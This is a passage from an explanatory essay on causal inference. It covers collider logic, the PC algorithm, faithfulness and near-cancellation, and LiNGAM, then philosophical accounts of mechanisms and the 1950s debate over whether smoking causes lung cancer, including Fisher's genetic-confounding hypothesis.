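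The formula for a collider, X → Z ← Y, is P(x) P(y) P(z | x, y), which gives the opposite pattern, with X and Y independent until Z is held fixed. If a survey shows this pattern and no outside variable is responsible, both arrows must point into Z.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, illustrates this with an invented survey of 422,742 people. Ten per cent of those who exercise are overweight, compared with 28 per cent of those who don't. Exercise might reduce weight, or being overweight might put people off exercise. The survey also records whether each person has recently visited the website Reddit:

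| Share who visited Reddit | Overweight | Not overweight |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13.8% | 14.1% |
| People who exercise | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| People who don't exercise | 15.6% | 15.8% |

Weight and internet use are almost unrelated in the whole population but correlate among people who exercise. If exercise affected both, or if one affected the other through exercise, they would normally correlate in the whole population too. Yudkowsky concludes that being overweight and using the internet both reduce exercise, and that exercise affects neither.

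Ilya Shpitser replied in the comments that a Bayesian network is not the same as a causal model. A Bayesian network is only a probability distribution that factorises along a graph. The graph is causal only if we also assume that deleting a variable's own factor correctly predicts what would happen if someone set that variable from outside. The survey included no interventions, so the causal part of the conclusion came from this assumption. Another reader objected that the method assumes a graph without cycles, but weight and exercise can affect each other over months.

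Hidden causes weaken the conclusion further. A gene that both raised weight and discouraged exercise would produce the same independences as an arrow from weight to exercise. The table therefore supports the claim that exercise doesn't affect weight more strongly than the claim that weight affects exercise. Even the independence is a matter of judgement, because a standard test at the 5 per cent threshold rejects it in a sample this large (p ≈ 0.04). An algorithm using that threshold would connect all three variables and could not determine the direction of any arrow.

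### Markov equivalence and faithfulness

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if d-separation implies the same independences in both. Two graphs are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected. The two chains and the fork form one equivalence class, while the collider is alone in its class. A chain of 50 variables belongs to a class of 50 graphs, because the arrows could run outwards from any of them.

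Independences in the data can at best identify the Markov equivalence class, and even this requires both the Markov condition and faithfulness. A distribution is faithful to a graph if its only independences are those that d-separation implies. Under faithfulness, if two variables are independent, either marginally or conditional on other variables, no arrow connects them.

Four variables can have 18,300 different patterns of conditional independence, and graphs without cycles can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them, according to a count cited in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003). A dataset that matches one of the representable patterns is therefore some evidence for a graph, but the count also raises the question of why real data would fall within so small a share of the possible patterns.

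### The PC algorithm on four variables

The best-known procedure is the PC algorithm, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, set out the theory behind it. Suppose that rain (A) and a sprinkler on a timer (B) both make a path wet (C), and that wet paths make people fall (D). The true graph has the arrows A → C, B → C and C → D. An analyst who has only four unlabelled columns of data, but enough rows to judge independence correctly, would proceed as follows:

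1. Connect every pair of variables, which gives six lines without arrowheads.
2. Test each pair for independence. Only A and B are independent, so remove the line A–B and note that it took no other variable to separate them.
3. Test each remaining pair among cases with the same value of one neighbouring variable. A and D are independent given C, and so are B and D. Remove both lines and note that C separated each pair.
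4. Repeat with two neighbouring variables held fixed. The lines A–C, B–C and C–D all survive.
5. Find every pair of unconnected variables that share a neighbour. If the neighbour was not needed to separate them, it is a collider. A and B share C and were independent without it, so the arrows are A → C and B → C.
6. Orient any remaining line that has only one possible direction. If D → C were correct, C would be a collider between A and D, but A and D became independent only when C was held fixed. The arrow is therefore C → D.

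No other graph is Markov equivalent to this one, so the PC algorithm recovers every arrow. The algorithm assumes that no two of the variables share a hidden cause, but the arrow from C to D can be inferred without this assumption. Suppose a hidden variable U affected both C and D. Then C would be a collider on the path A → C ← U → D, and holding C fixed would make A and D correlate. A and D don't correlate when C is held fixed, so under faithfulness there is no such U. Hidden causes could still explain the connections between A and C and between B and C.

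This is the strongest case for learning causes from correlations. The analyst can conclude that drying the path would prevent falls, and can estimate how many by comparing falls on wet and dry days. This requires no experiment, no information about which event came first and no idea of why people slip on wet surfaces, but it does require the columns for rain and the sprinkler. Without those columns, the data would fit either direction of causation between wetness and falls.

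### Orienting a single pair from its noise

Independence tests cannot orient the arrow between an isolated pair of variables, because X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent. Some methods can learn more by making assumptions about the form of the structural equations. The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) assumes that effects are linear and that the background factors are independent and do not follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

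Suppose one coin toss sets X to 1 or −1, a second sets N to 1 or −1, and Y = X + N. Y is then −2, 0 or 2. The best line for predicting Y from X is Y = X, and its errors are the values of N, which are equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever X is. The best line for predicting X from Y is X = Y/2, which is exact when Y is 2 or −2 but misses by 1 when Y is 0. These errors depend on Y, so X cannot be written as a linear function of Y plus independent noise, and the arrow must be X → Y.

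If X and N were both Gaussian, the errors would be independent in both directions, and the comparison would not show which variable is the cause. When the relation is curved and the noise is additive, the comparison usually does show the direction, even if the noise is Gaussian.

These methods need no third variable, but they rely instead on an assumption about equations that the analyst has never seen. A hidden common cause can mislead them, and they may fail when the noise is close to Gaussian. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, simulated linear systems with 50 variables and 1,000 observations and found that a version of LiNGAM became less accurate as the noise approached a Gaussian distribution. They know of no theory that relates the degree of non-Gaussianity to the sample size the method needs.

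### When effects cancel

Faithfulness fails if two effects cancel. Robins and colleagues give an example in which X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z is an unmeasured common cause:

- X = aZ + noise
- Y = bX + cZ + noise

With every variable scaled to a variance of 1, the correlation between X and Y is b + ac. If a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8, this is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. Smoking has a large effect on disease, yet the two are independent, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would conclude that smoking is harmless.

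Defenders reply that if a, b and c were drawn from any continuous distribution, the probability of exact cancellation (b = −ac) would be zero. This reply is weaker when something regulates the system. For example, a good thermostat turns up the heating on cold days by just enough to keep the room temperature steady, so the indoor temperature may correlate with neither the weather nor the heating.

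Near-cancellation is a bigger problem because it can occur without such an accident. If c is −0.79 instead of −0.8, the effect of smoking is still 0.72 and the distribution is faithful, but the correlation is only 0.009. A study would need roughly 50,000 people to have an even chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. With c = −0.799, the effect of smoking is the same, but the study would need about 5 million people.

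Robins and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, turned this into a general result. A test is pointwise consistent if, for each faithful distribution, the chance of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size can guarantee a low chance of error for all faithful distributions with an effect above some minimum. The tests that discovery algorithms use can be pointwise consistent, but no uniformly consistent test exists if there may be hidden common causes, whatever else the investigator measures. In the four-variable graph, there is no uniformly consistent test for the effect of C on D even without hidden common causes, if the analyst doesn't know the time order. An algorithm can therefore converge on the right answer as the sample grows, even though no one can say how large a sample would be enough.

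*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) examined how often near-cancellation occurs in random linear systems of 10 variables, where each variable had two neighbours on average and the coefficients were spread evenly between −1 and 1. It looked for partial correlations, meaning linear correlations with other variables held fixed, that were close to zero even though the graph allowed them to be nonzero.

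| Threshold | Share of systems with a partial correlation below it | Approximate sample for an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | 400 |
| 0.01 | About 90% | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70% | 4 million |

The shares were higher in denser graphs. Excluding weak effects lowered them in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where many paths can cancel. The standard is demanding, because ten variables have 11,520 possible partial correlations and a system counts if even one is small. An algorithm could miss one connection and still get most of the others right. But counting only partial correlations between directly connected variables, with fewer variables held fixed, reduced the shares only slightly. The shares also depend on the spread of the coefficients, and would be higher if the coefficients were concentrated near zero.

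Defenders also point out that other methods make similar assumptions. A researcher who drops variables with small regression coefficients assumes that no correlation means no effect. Robins and colleagues add that even when the investigator has measured every confounder, uniformly consistent tests do not exist if the confounders take many values and nothing limits how irregularly they affect the other variables. This is a fair reply to critics who demand uniform consistency only of discovery algorithms. Randomised trials still have an advantage over the algorithms, because they do allow uniformly consistent tests.

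Another response is to rule out near-cancellation by assumption. Strong faithfulness requires every partial correlation to exceed some minimum size unless the graph forces it to be zero. This can make uniform consistency possible, but the table above suggests that the assumption often fails. Spirtes and the philosopher Jiji Zhang proposed a less restrictive assumption that is still sufficient for learning some features of a graph, though the method sometimes returns "undecidable". Knowing the time order can help even more. Uhler and colleagues note that if the analyst knows the order of the variables and there are no hidden causes, each possible arrow corresponds to one coefficient, and testing whether that coefficient is zero does not require faithfulness.

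### How likely is it that nothing was left out?

In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*, Robins and Wasserman (1999) challenge a different premise. When X and Y appear independent, either X has no effect on Y and there is no confounding, or X's effect and some confounding nearly cancel. Which explanation is more probable depends on how probable it was, before anyone saw the data, that X and Y had no unmeasured common cause.

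Suppose the chance of no effect and no confounding is 1 in 1,000, and that otherwise the true correlation is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A study of 10,000 people finds a correlation within 0.02 of zero. When there is an effect or confounding, near-cancellation produces a correlation this small about 2 per cent of the time, so near-cancellation is still about twenty times as probable as the absence of any link. If a study of 100 million people finds a correlation within 0.0002 of zero, the absence of any link becomes about five times as probable as near-cancellation.

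A large enough sample therefore settles the question in favour of the algorithm if the initial probability is fixed. Robins and Wasserman show that it may not if that probability is small relative to the sample size. They argue that this is the case in epidemiology, economics and social science, where there are so many potential confounders that the chance that none of them affects both variables is very small. They conclude that observational studies cannot reliably confirm or exclude small effects, and that even fairly large correlations do not justify a causal claim without knowledge of the subject.

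Meehl's questionnaire suggests they are right about at least some fields. Every pair of variables in his first cross-tabulation was correlated, so the PC algorithm would have had no line to remove in its first round of tests. The argument is weaker where investigators have good reason to think many variables are unconnected, as with the sprinkler on its timer, but that reason is background knowledge.

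In *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues defend automated search partly on practical grounds. Textbook examples used to have fewer than ten variables and some background knowledge. Brain imaging and gene-expression studies can have tens of thousands of variables and little such knowledge, and no person could compare the possible graphs by hand. This is a good reason to use algorithms to suggest experiments, but a shortage of background knowledge does not make hidden causes less likely.

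### "No causes in, no causes out"

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a more general limit, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They divide questions into three layers: what occurs together, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The theorem implies that, for almost every structural model, knowing the answers to all the questions in one layer is not enough to answer every question in the layer above.

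Different causal structures can produce the same observed distribution, even with only two variables. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and agree in 90 per cent of cases. This could be because X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden variable causes both. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 could raise the probability that Y = 1 from 0.5 to as much as 0.9. In the other two cases, the probability would stay at 0.5.

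The theorem does not contradict the result of the PC algorithm, because it places no restriction on hidden causes or on the form of the equations. The algorithm gets its answer by restricting the models it considers. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the general point in the slogan "no causes in, no causes out". In causal discovery, the causes come in through these assumptions:

- The causal Markov condition, under which a correlation that remains after holding a variable's direct causes fixed must have a causal explanation.
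- Faithfulness, under which an independence means that a causal connection is absent.
- The absence of cycles.
- The absence of hidden common causes and of selection on a collider. Some algorithms drop this assumption and orient fewer arrows.
- For methods such as LiNGAM, the form of the structural equations and of the noise.

None of these assumptions specifies a particular cause or mechanism, so an analyst can combine them with data and reach a specific causal conclusion, such as that wet paths lead to falls, without having assumed it. In this sense, causal structure can be learned without knowing the mechanism, but not from data alone. Whether the assumptions are reasonable varies by field, and observational data cannot fully test them. Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers often choose among such assumptions by convention and give too little attention to simpler ones, such as a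 known time order, that are realistic in many studies.

### How well the algorithms perform

The assumptions are hard to test directly, so it would help to know how often the algorithms get the right answer. Few real datasets come with a known causal graph to check against, so most evaluations use simulations. As real test cases, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists a network of 11 signalling proteins with 17 connections, where experimental data can confirm the direction of the arrows, and the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices whose variables a computer can set directly. Another collection has 102 pairs of real variables with a known causal direction.

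*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on three kinds of simulated system: abstract ones, everyday processes such as the spread of wildfire smoke into homes, and systems built around scientific equations. Each method received 1,000 observations per system. The scores below combine the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows the method finds. A perfect score is 1.

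| Method | Abstract | Everyday processes | Scientific equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES, which searches for the best-scoring graph | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

By this measure, the PC algorithm was only slightly better than putting the variables in a random order and running regressions. It did much better on the number of changes needed to turn the estimated graph into the true one. For everyday processes, its graphs needed an average of 34 changes, compared with 93 for the random order. A neural network introduced in *FoundCause* (2026) and trained on other simulated systems had the best scores. Li and colleagues warn that such models may do well partly because their training systems resemble the test systems.

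A method can also do well in simulations for the wrong reason. In many simulations, variables further down the causal order have larger variances, so a method that sorts variables by variance can recover much of the graph. In real data, switching a variable from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 without changing what causes what. Kugler and colleagues found that the ranking of methods also depends on the graphs in the test. On random graphs, a method that can identify only the equivalence class beat a version of LiNGAM whose assumptions all held, because most of the classes were small, but LiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables. When Li and colleagues tested methods on real tables with published graphs, the rankings changed again, and methods that had succeeded on simulated systems did not reliably succeed on the real data.

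## What a mechanism is and what counts as evidence of one

An arrow in a causal graph means that one variable affects another but doesn't show how. A mechanism is the set of parts and activities, or the chain of physical or social steps, by which a cause produces its effect. Philosophers have proposed several more exact definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they have mostly tried to describe how scientists use the word rather than find necessary and sufficient conditions.

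### Organised parts

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to finishing conditions. In one of its examples, a nerve cell signals to its neighbour by releasing molecules called neurotransmitters, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while drifting and binding are activities. Organisation matters because the cells must be close enough for the molecules to cross. The explanation has a gap if nobody can say which activity leads from one stage to the next.

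*An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) uses a looser definition by the philosophers Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson, in which a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. This definition doesn't require a start or a finish, so it covers a heart that pumps in a continuous cycle. But Williamson's own example of a chimney fits even this definition poorly, because the bricks don't do anything and the chimney draws smoke out of a room because of how they are arranged.

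### Continuous processes

Other mechanisms consist of something that travels. An artificial pacemaker, for example, sends an electrical signal along a wire to the heart. Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, tries to distinguish such causal processes from "pseudo processes", which only look continuous. He imagines a rotating spotlight in the middle of a circular building. A pulse of light from the lamp to the wall is a causal process, and if you put a red filter in its path, it stays red the rest of the way. The spot that moves around the wall is a pseudo process. You can turn it red at one point on the wall, but it will be white again as soon as it moves on.

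Salmon had once defined a causal process by this ability to carry a mark, but Nancy Cartwright found a counterexample. Suppose someone puts a red lens on the lamp just before the spot reaches the filter at the wall. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red, although it is still a pseudo process. Salmon could exclude this case only by requiring that the spot would have stayed white without the filter, and he wanted a definition that did not depend on what would have happened. He therefore adopted a proposal by the philosopher Phil Dowe that causal processes carry a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. If a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window together and it shatters, the ball is the cause, because the flying glass has far more momentum than the molecule brought.

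Marks are still useful for finding causal processes, as when researchers follow a radioactive tracer through the body. Machamer and colleagues accept that some interactions in physics may involve nothing more than conserved quantities, but they think biologists know much more about how molecules produce changes. Many mechanisms in medicine combine organised parts with a travelling process. For example, the pacemaker and the heart are both systems of parts, and the signal in the wire connects them.

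### Relations that survive intervention

Neither definition fully explains what it means for one stage to "produce" the next. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, answers this with interventions. A relation between X and Y is causal if it continues to hold, at least approximately, under some interventions that change X. One of his examples is a block sliding down a slope. If φ is the angle of the slope, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction, the block accelerates at

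a = g sin φ − μg cos φ

The second term comes from the rule that friction equals μ times the force pressing the block against the slope. Although this rule is not a law of nature, since it fails under very large forces and anyone can change μ with grease or sandpaper, it holds over a range of forces, so an engineer can use it to control the friction. By contrast, the correlation between barometer readings and storms fails under every intervention on the barometer.

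Woodward also requires modularity, meaning that it must be possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing how the others behave. On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.4, the block accelerates at about 1.5 metres per second squared. Greasing the slope doesn't affect gravity, so if grease lowers μ to 0.1, we can keep the gravity term, replace the friction term and predict about 4.1. The do(x) operation relies on the same property when it replaces one structural equation and leaves the rest unchanged.

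Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that causation can exist without modularity. A lever may be an example. If it doubles the force on a load, it halves the distance the load moves, and shifting the pivot changes both relations at once. Woodward answers that in such cases we have divided the mechanism into the wrong parts. That seems reasonable for the lever, which is naturally a single part, but it makes modularity a test of whether we have found separate parts, not whether causation is present. The test can still be hard to pass. Woodward notes that psychologists often draw the mind as boxes joined by arrows, but rarely have convincing evidence that anyone could change one box without changing the others.

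### Variables, equations and stories

Williamson distinguishes mechanisms from causal networks because a mechanism also includes the arrangement of its parts in space and time and the levels at which they operate. A causal graph of the nerve signal might run from voltage in the first cell to neurotransmitter release, then to receptor binding and finally to voltage in the second cell. It would omit the width of the gap between the cells and the shapes that allow the molecules to bind. An analyst could add the width of the gap as another variable, so the difference is partly one of detail, but they would have to know about the gap first.

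Some authors call a single structural equation a mechanism, but an equation can be correct even when nobody knows how the cause produces its effect. The friction rule gives the force on the block without describing the contact between the two surfaces. That contact is complicated and, as Woodward points out, not well understood from fundamental theory.

A detailed, plausible story can also lack evidence. Parkkinen and colleagues call such accounts "just-so stories" and insist that a proposed mechanism needs support from research. People can easily invent a biological route from almost any cause to almost any effect, and such stories have sometimes led doctors to recommend harmful treatments.

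### Knowing that a mechanism exists

Researchers can know that some mechanism links a cause to its effect without knowing what that mechanism is. Doctors used general anaesthetics successfully for a long time without knowing how they worked. Abacavir, an HIV drug licensed in the United States in 1998, caused a life-threatening reaction in about 5 per cent of users, and at first nobody could predict which patients were at risk.

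Williamson describes how trials alone can show that a mechanism exists. Suppose several large, independent and well-run trials find a strong correlation in the same direction. Suppose also that researchers have ruled out multiple testing, time trends and overlapping definitions, and know of nothing else that counts against a mechanism. Then only causation and reverse causation remain of his thirteen explanations for a correlation, and either would involve a mechanism linking the two variables. If the treatment came first, that rules out reverse causation too.

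Williamson thinks evidence this strong is rare. The argument also gives the causal claim no independent support, because its evidence for the mechanism is the same correlations and elimination of alternatives that already support the claim. Independent support has to come from evidence about the details of the mechanism, though researchers may not need all of them. They do need reason to think the mechanism operates in enough people to account for the size of the correlation.

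### Where the evidence comes from

Suppose researchers think that a drug prevents strokes by relaxing the muscle in artery walls, which lowers blood pressure. They could use several sources of evidence:

| Source | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory manipulation | The drug relaxes strips of artery in a dish | Whether enough of it reaches the arteries of a living patient |
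| Imaging and autopsy | Patients who took the drug have wider arteries and less damage to blood vessels in the brain | Whether the drug is the reason |
| Animal experiments | The drug lowers blood pressure in rats, but not if the researchers first block its receptor | Whether human arteries respond in the same way |
| Established theory | Wider vessels offer less resistance to blood | Whether the heart compensates by pumping harder |
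| Simulation | The measured relaxation is enough to explain the fall in pressure | Whether the model's assumptions are true |
| Trial that measures blood pressure | The drug lowers blood pressure in patients | Whether this prevents strokes |
| Trial that measures strokes | The drug prevents strokes | How it does so |

An association study measures a supposed cause and effect and estimates their correlation, whether in a trial or by observation. A mechanistic study looks for the steps between them. The same study can be both, depending on the claim. A trial that measures a drug's effect on blood pressure is an association study for the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure. It is a mechanistic study for the claim that the drug prevents strokes, because lowering blood pressure is a step by which it might prevent them.

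Mechanistic studies have their own sources of error. Preparing a tissue sample can create structures that do not exist in the body, and an experiment on isolated cells removes most of what normally surrounds them. Simple systems are easier to understand but usually less like a human being. Researchers can be more confident in a step of a mechanism if methods with different weaknesses all detect it.

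Analogy with a known mechanism can suggest where to look. Mallal and colleagues (2002), whose work Parkkinen and colleagues describe, noticed that several drug reactions similar to the one caused by abacavir involve molecules that present a drug to the immune system. They found that the abacavir reaction occurred only in patients with one variant of a gene for such a molecule. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing abacavir, and the reaction has become much less common. The analogy narrowed the search, but it would have been weak evidence without the genetic findings.

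### Absences and double prevention

A cause can be an absence, as when a patient's heart stops because nobody treated them. No physical process can start from a treatment that never took place. Williamson suggests that in many such cases we can look for the mechanism that would have operated otherwise, which here would lead from the treatment to a heartbeat. This doesn't work for every case. If a lack of treatment causes a blood clot, the alternative is that treatment leads to no clot, and a physical process can't end in an absence either. He treats such cases as exceptions and says they cause little trouble in practice. Doctors can still explain how clots form and which step the treatment would have blocked.

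Double prevention is harder for Salmon because both the cause and the effect are real events. In Woodward's example, the bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes to digest the sugar lactose when lactose is available. In the biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod's model, a regulatory gene produces a repressor protein that binds to the bacterium's DNA and blocks the enzyme genes. When lactose is present, some of it becomes allolactose, which disables the repressor, and the cell can then make the enzymes. Allolactose causes enzyme production by stopping the repressor from preventing it, and there is no obvious transfer of energy from the allolactose to the enzymes.

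In *Causation by Disconnection*, Schaffer (2000) concludes from cases like this that a cause need not have any physical connection to its effect. Dowe responds that these cases are not strictly causation. Biologists would have little reason to accept this, because adding lactose reliably makes the bacteria produce the enzymes. Woodward's account counts the case as causation, since the relation holds when someone intervenes on the lactose.

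Experiments that change one part at a time support the model. When a mutation in the regulatory gene stops bacteria from making the repressor, they produce the enzymes with or without lactose, which would be surprising if lactose acted directly on the enzyme genes. Other mutants lack working genes for both the repressor and one of the enzymes. When researchers introduce working copies of both genes, the cells make the enzyme for a while and then stop, apparently because enough repressor has built up.

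Woodward also warns that a series of causal steps doesn't guarantee that the first event causes the last. He cites an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A dog bites off a man's right forefinger, so the man uses his left forefinger to press a button that sets off a bomb. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing with his left hand caused the explosion. But the bite did not cause the explosion, since he would have pressed the button anyway.

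### Does every step need its own mechanism?

*Reductionism is not the ultimate tool for causal inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that explaining how X affects Z through Y requires knowing that X affects Y and that Y affects Z, which turns one causal question into two. Each step might need its own mechanism, and in the worst case the search would continue down to quantum field theory.

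The search can stop earlier, at any step that experiments support directly. An engineer can confirm the friction rule by varying the load, without knowing what happens where the surfaces touch. This stops the regress, but it also means we can sometimes support a causal claim without knowing the details of its mechanism.

Dividing a causal claim into steps is useful when the steps are easier to test than the whole, as they often are. A chemical may take decades to cause a disease, and nobody could ethically give it to people as a test, but a laboratory can test in a week whether it damages cells. Single steps can also have stronger correlations than the whole chain. In a linear chain with three links, each with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the first variable and the last is only 0.125. A study would need about 250 people for an even chance of detecting that correlation, compared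 with about 16 for each link.

Dawid and colleagues describe a related idea from process tracing, a social science method that looks for evidence at many points along a chain. In the most optimistic version of this idea, the link between any two neighbouring points becomes less questionable as researchers observe more points. But each added link is also another place to be wrong. If a chain has ten steps and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 35 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of the whole chain, we would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each step.

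An overall effect is sometimes easier to test than the steps that produce it. Suppose a job-training course raises earnings by making people more confident. Researchers can test whether the course raises earnings by assigning places by lottery. They can't assign confidence that way, and people who gain confidence may differ in other ways that affect their pay. The effect of confidence on earnings is therefore open to confounding, even though the effect of the course is not. This problem is common in social science, where the intermediate steps are often beliefs or motives that researchers can't set directly.

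Testing the steps of a mechanism separately can also mislead when the steps occur in different people. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in half of patients, but lower blood pressure prevents strokes only in the other half. Separate studies could correctly find that, on average, the drug lowers blood pressure and lower blood pressure prevents strokes, yet the drug would prevent no strokes by lowering blood pressure. Even if both steps occur in the same patients, the drug may also raise the risk of stroke in some other way, so only a study that measures strokes can show its net effect.

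## How smoking was argued to cause lung cancer

Scientists concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer without running a randomised trial, and decades before anyone could describe in detail how smoke makes a cell cancerous. Most of their evidence was correlational. The 1950s dispute over their conclusion produced tools that researchers still use to judge whether a confounder could explain a correlation.

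In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis accounted for part of the rise. The main suspected causes of the rest were air pollution and tobacco. Traffic and cigarette smoking had both increased over the same period, so researchers had to compare individual people to separate their effects.

### The hospital patients and the doctors

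Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported a case-control study, which starts with people who already have a disease and compares their past with that of people who don't. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and, for each one, a cancer-free patient of the same sex and similar age, usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

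| | Lung cancer patients | Patients with other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Men who did not smoke | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who did not smoke | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers on 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

A case-control study can't measure risk directly, because the investigators decide how many healthy and sick people to include, but it can compare the odds of being a smoker in each group. Among the men, there were 647 smokers to 2 non-smokers in the lung cancer group and 622 to 27 in the comparison group, so the odds were about 14 times as high in the lung cancer group. For a rare disease, this ratio is close to the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk, as long as the comparison patients smoke about as much as the population that the cancer patients came from. The figure of 14 is rough because the lung cancer group included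 only two non-smokers.

Doll and Hill also used the comparison patients to estimate how many Londoners smoked each amount. From this, they estimated that the risk of lung cancer, compared with that of non-smokers, was about 6 times as high for people who smoked 3 cigarettes a day, 19 times for 10, 26 times for 20 and 49 times for 35. They called these estimates speculative.

The interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer, so they might have recorded heavier smoking in those patients. This could be checked with 209 patients whom the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer but who turned out not to have it. Their recorded smoking matched that of the other patients without the disease. Selection might also have biased the results, since everyone in the study was in hospital. We now know that smoking causes many other illnesses, so the comparison patients probably smoked more than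 other Londoners, which would have made the estimated effect too small.

Doll and Hill ruled out reverse causation because the lung cancer patients had started smoking before they developed symptoms. They could not think of a common cause that would lead people to smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was an important cause of the disease.

In 1951 they began a cohort study, which records people's habits first and then waits to see who falls ill. They wrote to about 60,000 British doctors, and about 40,000 replied. Neither the doctors' memories nor the investigators' records could be influenced by a diagnosis that nobody had made yet. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, gave these results:

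| Cigarettes a day | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors a year | Compared with non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1 to 14 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 15 to 24 | 1.39 | 20 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 |

A cohort study by the American Cancer Society found a similar gap. In *The Case Against the Cigarette*, the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld gives the annual death rates as 12.8 per 100,000 among non-smokers and 127.2 among cigarette smokers.

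### Fisher's common cause

The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of the theory of randomised experiments, accepted that smoking and lung cancer were correlated. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he gave two other explanations. One was that the early stages of cancer cause a slight chronic inflammation, which people soothe by smoking. The other, which he thought more likely, was that some people's genes dispose them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer:

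smoking ← genotype → lung cancer

If this graph is right, smokers have more lung cancer than non-smokers, but stopping people from smoking would not prevent any cases. The genotype opens a back-door path that no adjustment could block, because nobody had measured the genotype. Repeating the same kind of observation would not help either, since the correlation would appear under Fisher's hypothesis too. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he complained that nineteen investigations had confirmed the correlation this way. A trial that assigned a thousand teenagers to smoke and a thousand to abstain would have settled the question, but he accepted that nobody could run one.

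Fisher had some evidence that genotype influences smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that among German men, 24 per cent of identical twin pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51 per cent of non-identical pairs. A critic suggested that identical twins copy each other more. Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on female identical twins. Smoking habits differed in 4 of 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth and in 5 of 26 pairs raised together, so living together did not seem to explain the resemblance.

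Fisher had much less support for the other arrow, from genotype to lung cancer. He pointed out that inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, but he had no data on whether the genes that encourage people to smoke also give them lung cancer. His twins could in principle have tested this. Identical twins share a genotype, so if one smokes and the other doesn't, his hypothesis predicts that they face the same risk. But only twelve of the German pairs had distinctly different smoking habits. At the death rate in the American cohort, we would expect about one lung cancer death among twelve cigarette smokers in 65 years.

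Fisher also thought that some findings counted against smoking as a cause. In the hospital study, 62 per cent of smokers with lung cancer said that they inhaled, compared with 67 per cent of the other smokers. If smoke caused the disease by touching the lungs, the smokers with lung cancer should have been more likely to inhale, especially as heavy smokers inhaled more. Fisher joked that people who blamed cigarettes should also believe that inhaling protects against the disease. Doll and Hill had found the result puzzling too, but the difference disappeared when they compared the lung cancer patients with everyone else they had interviewed. The original difference was also small, with the odds of inhaling about a fifth lower among the smokers with lung cancer. By comparison, the odds of being a smoker at all were 14 times as high among men with lung cancer as among the other men.

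Fisher's argument from trends was weaker. He noted that women had taken up smoking rapidly over fifty years, yet lung cancer was rising faster in men. But if the disease takes decades to develop, women's recent smoking would not yet show in their death rates. Most women old enough to be at high risk in 1950 had never smoked or had only recently started. Lung cancer deaths among women climbed steeply in later decades. Fisher conceded that a fixed genotype couldn't explain a rise over time, though he thought smoking couldn't either.

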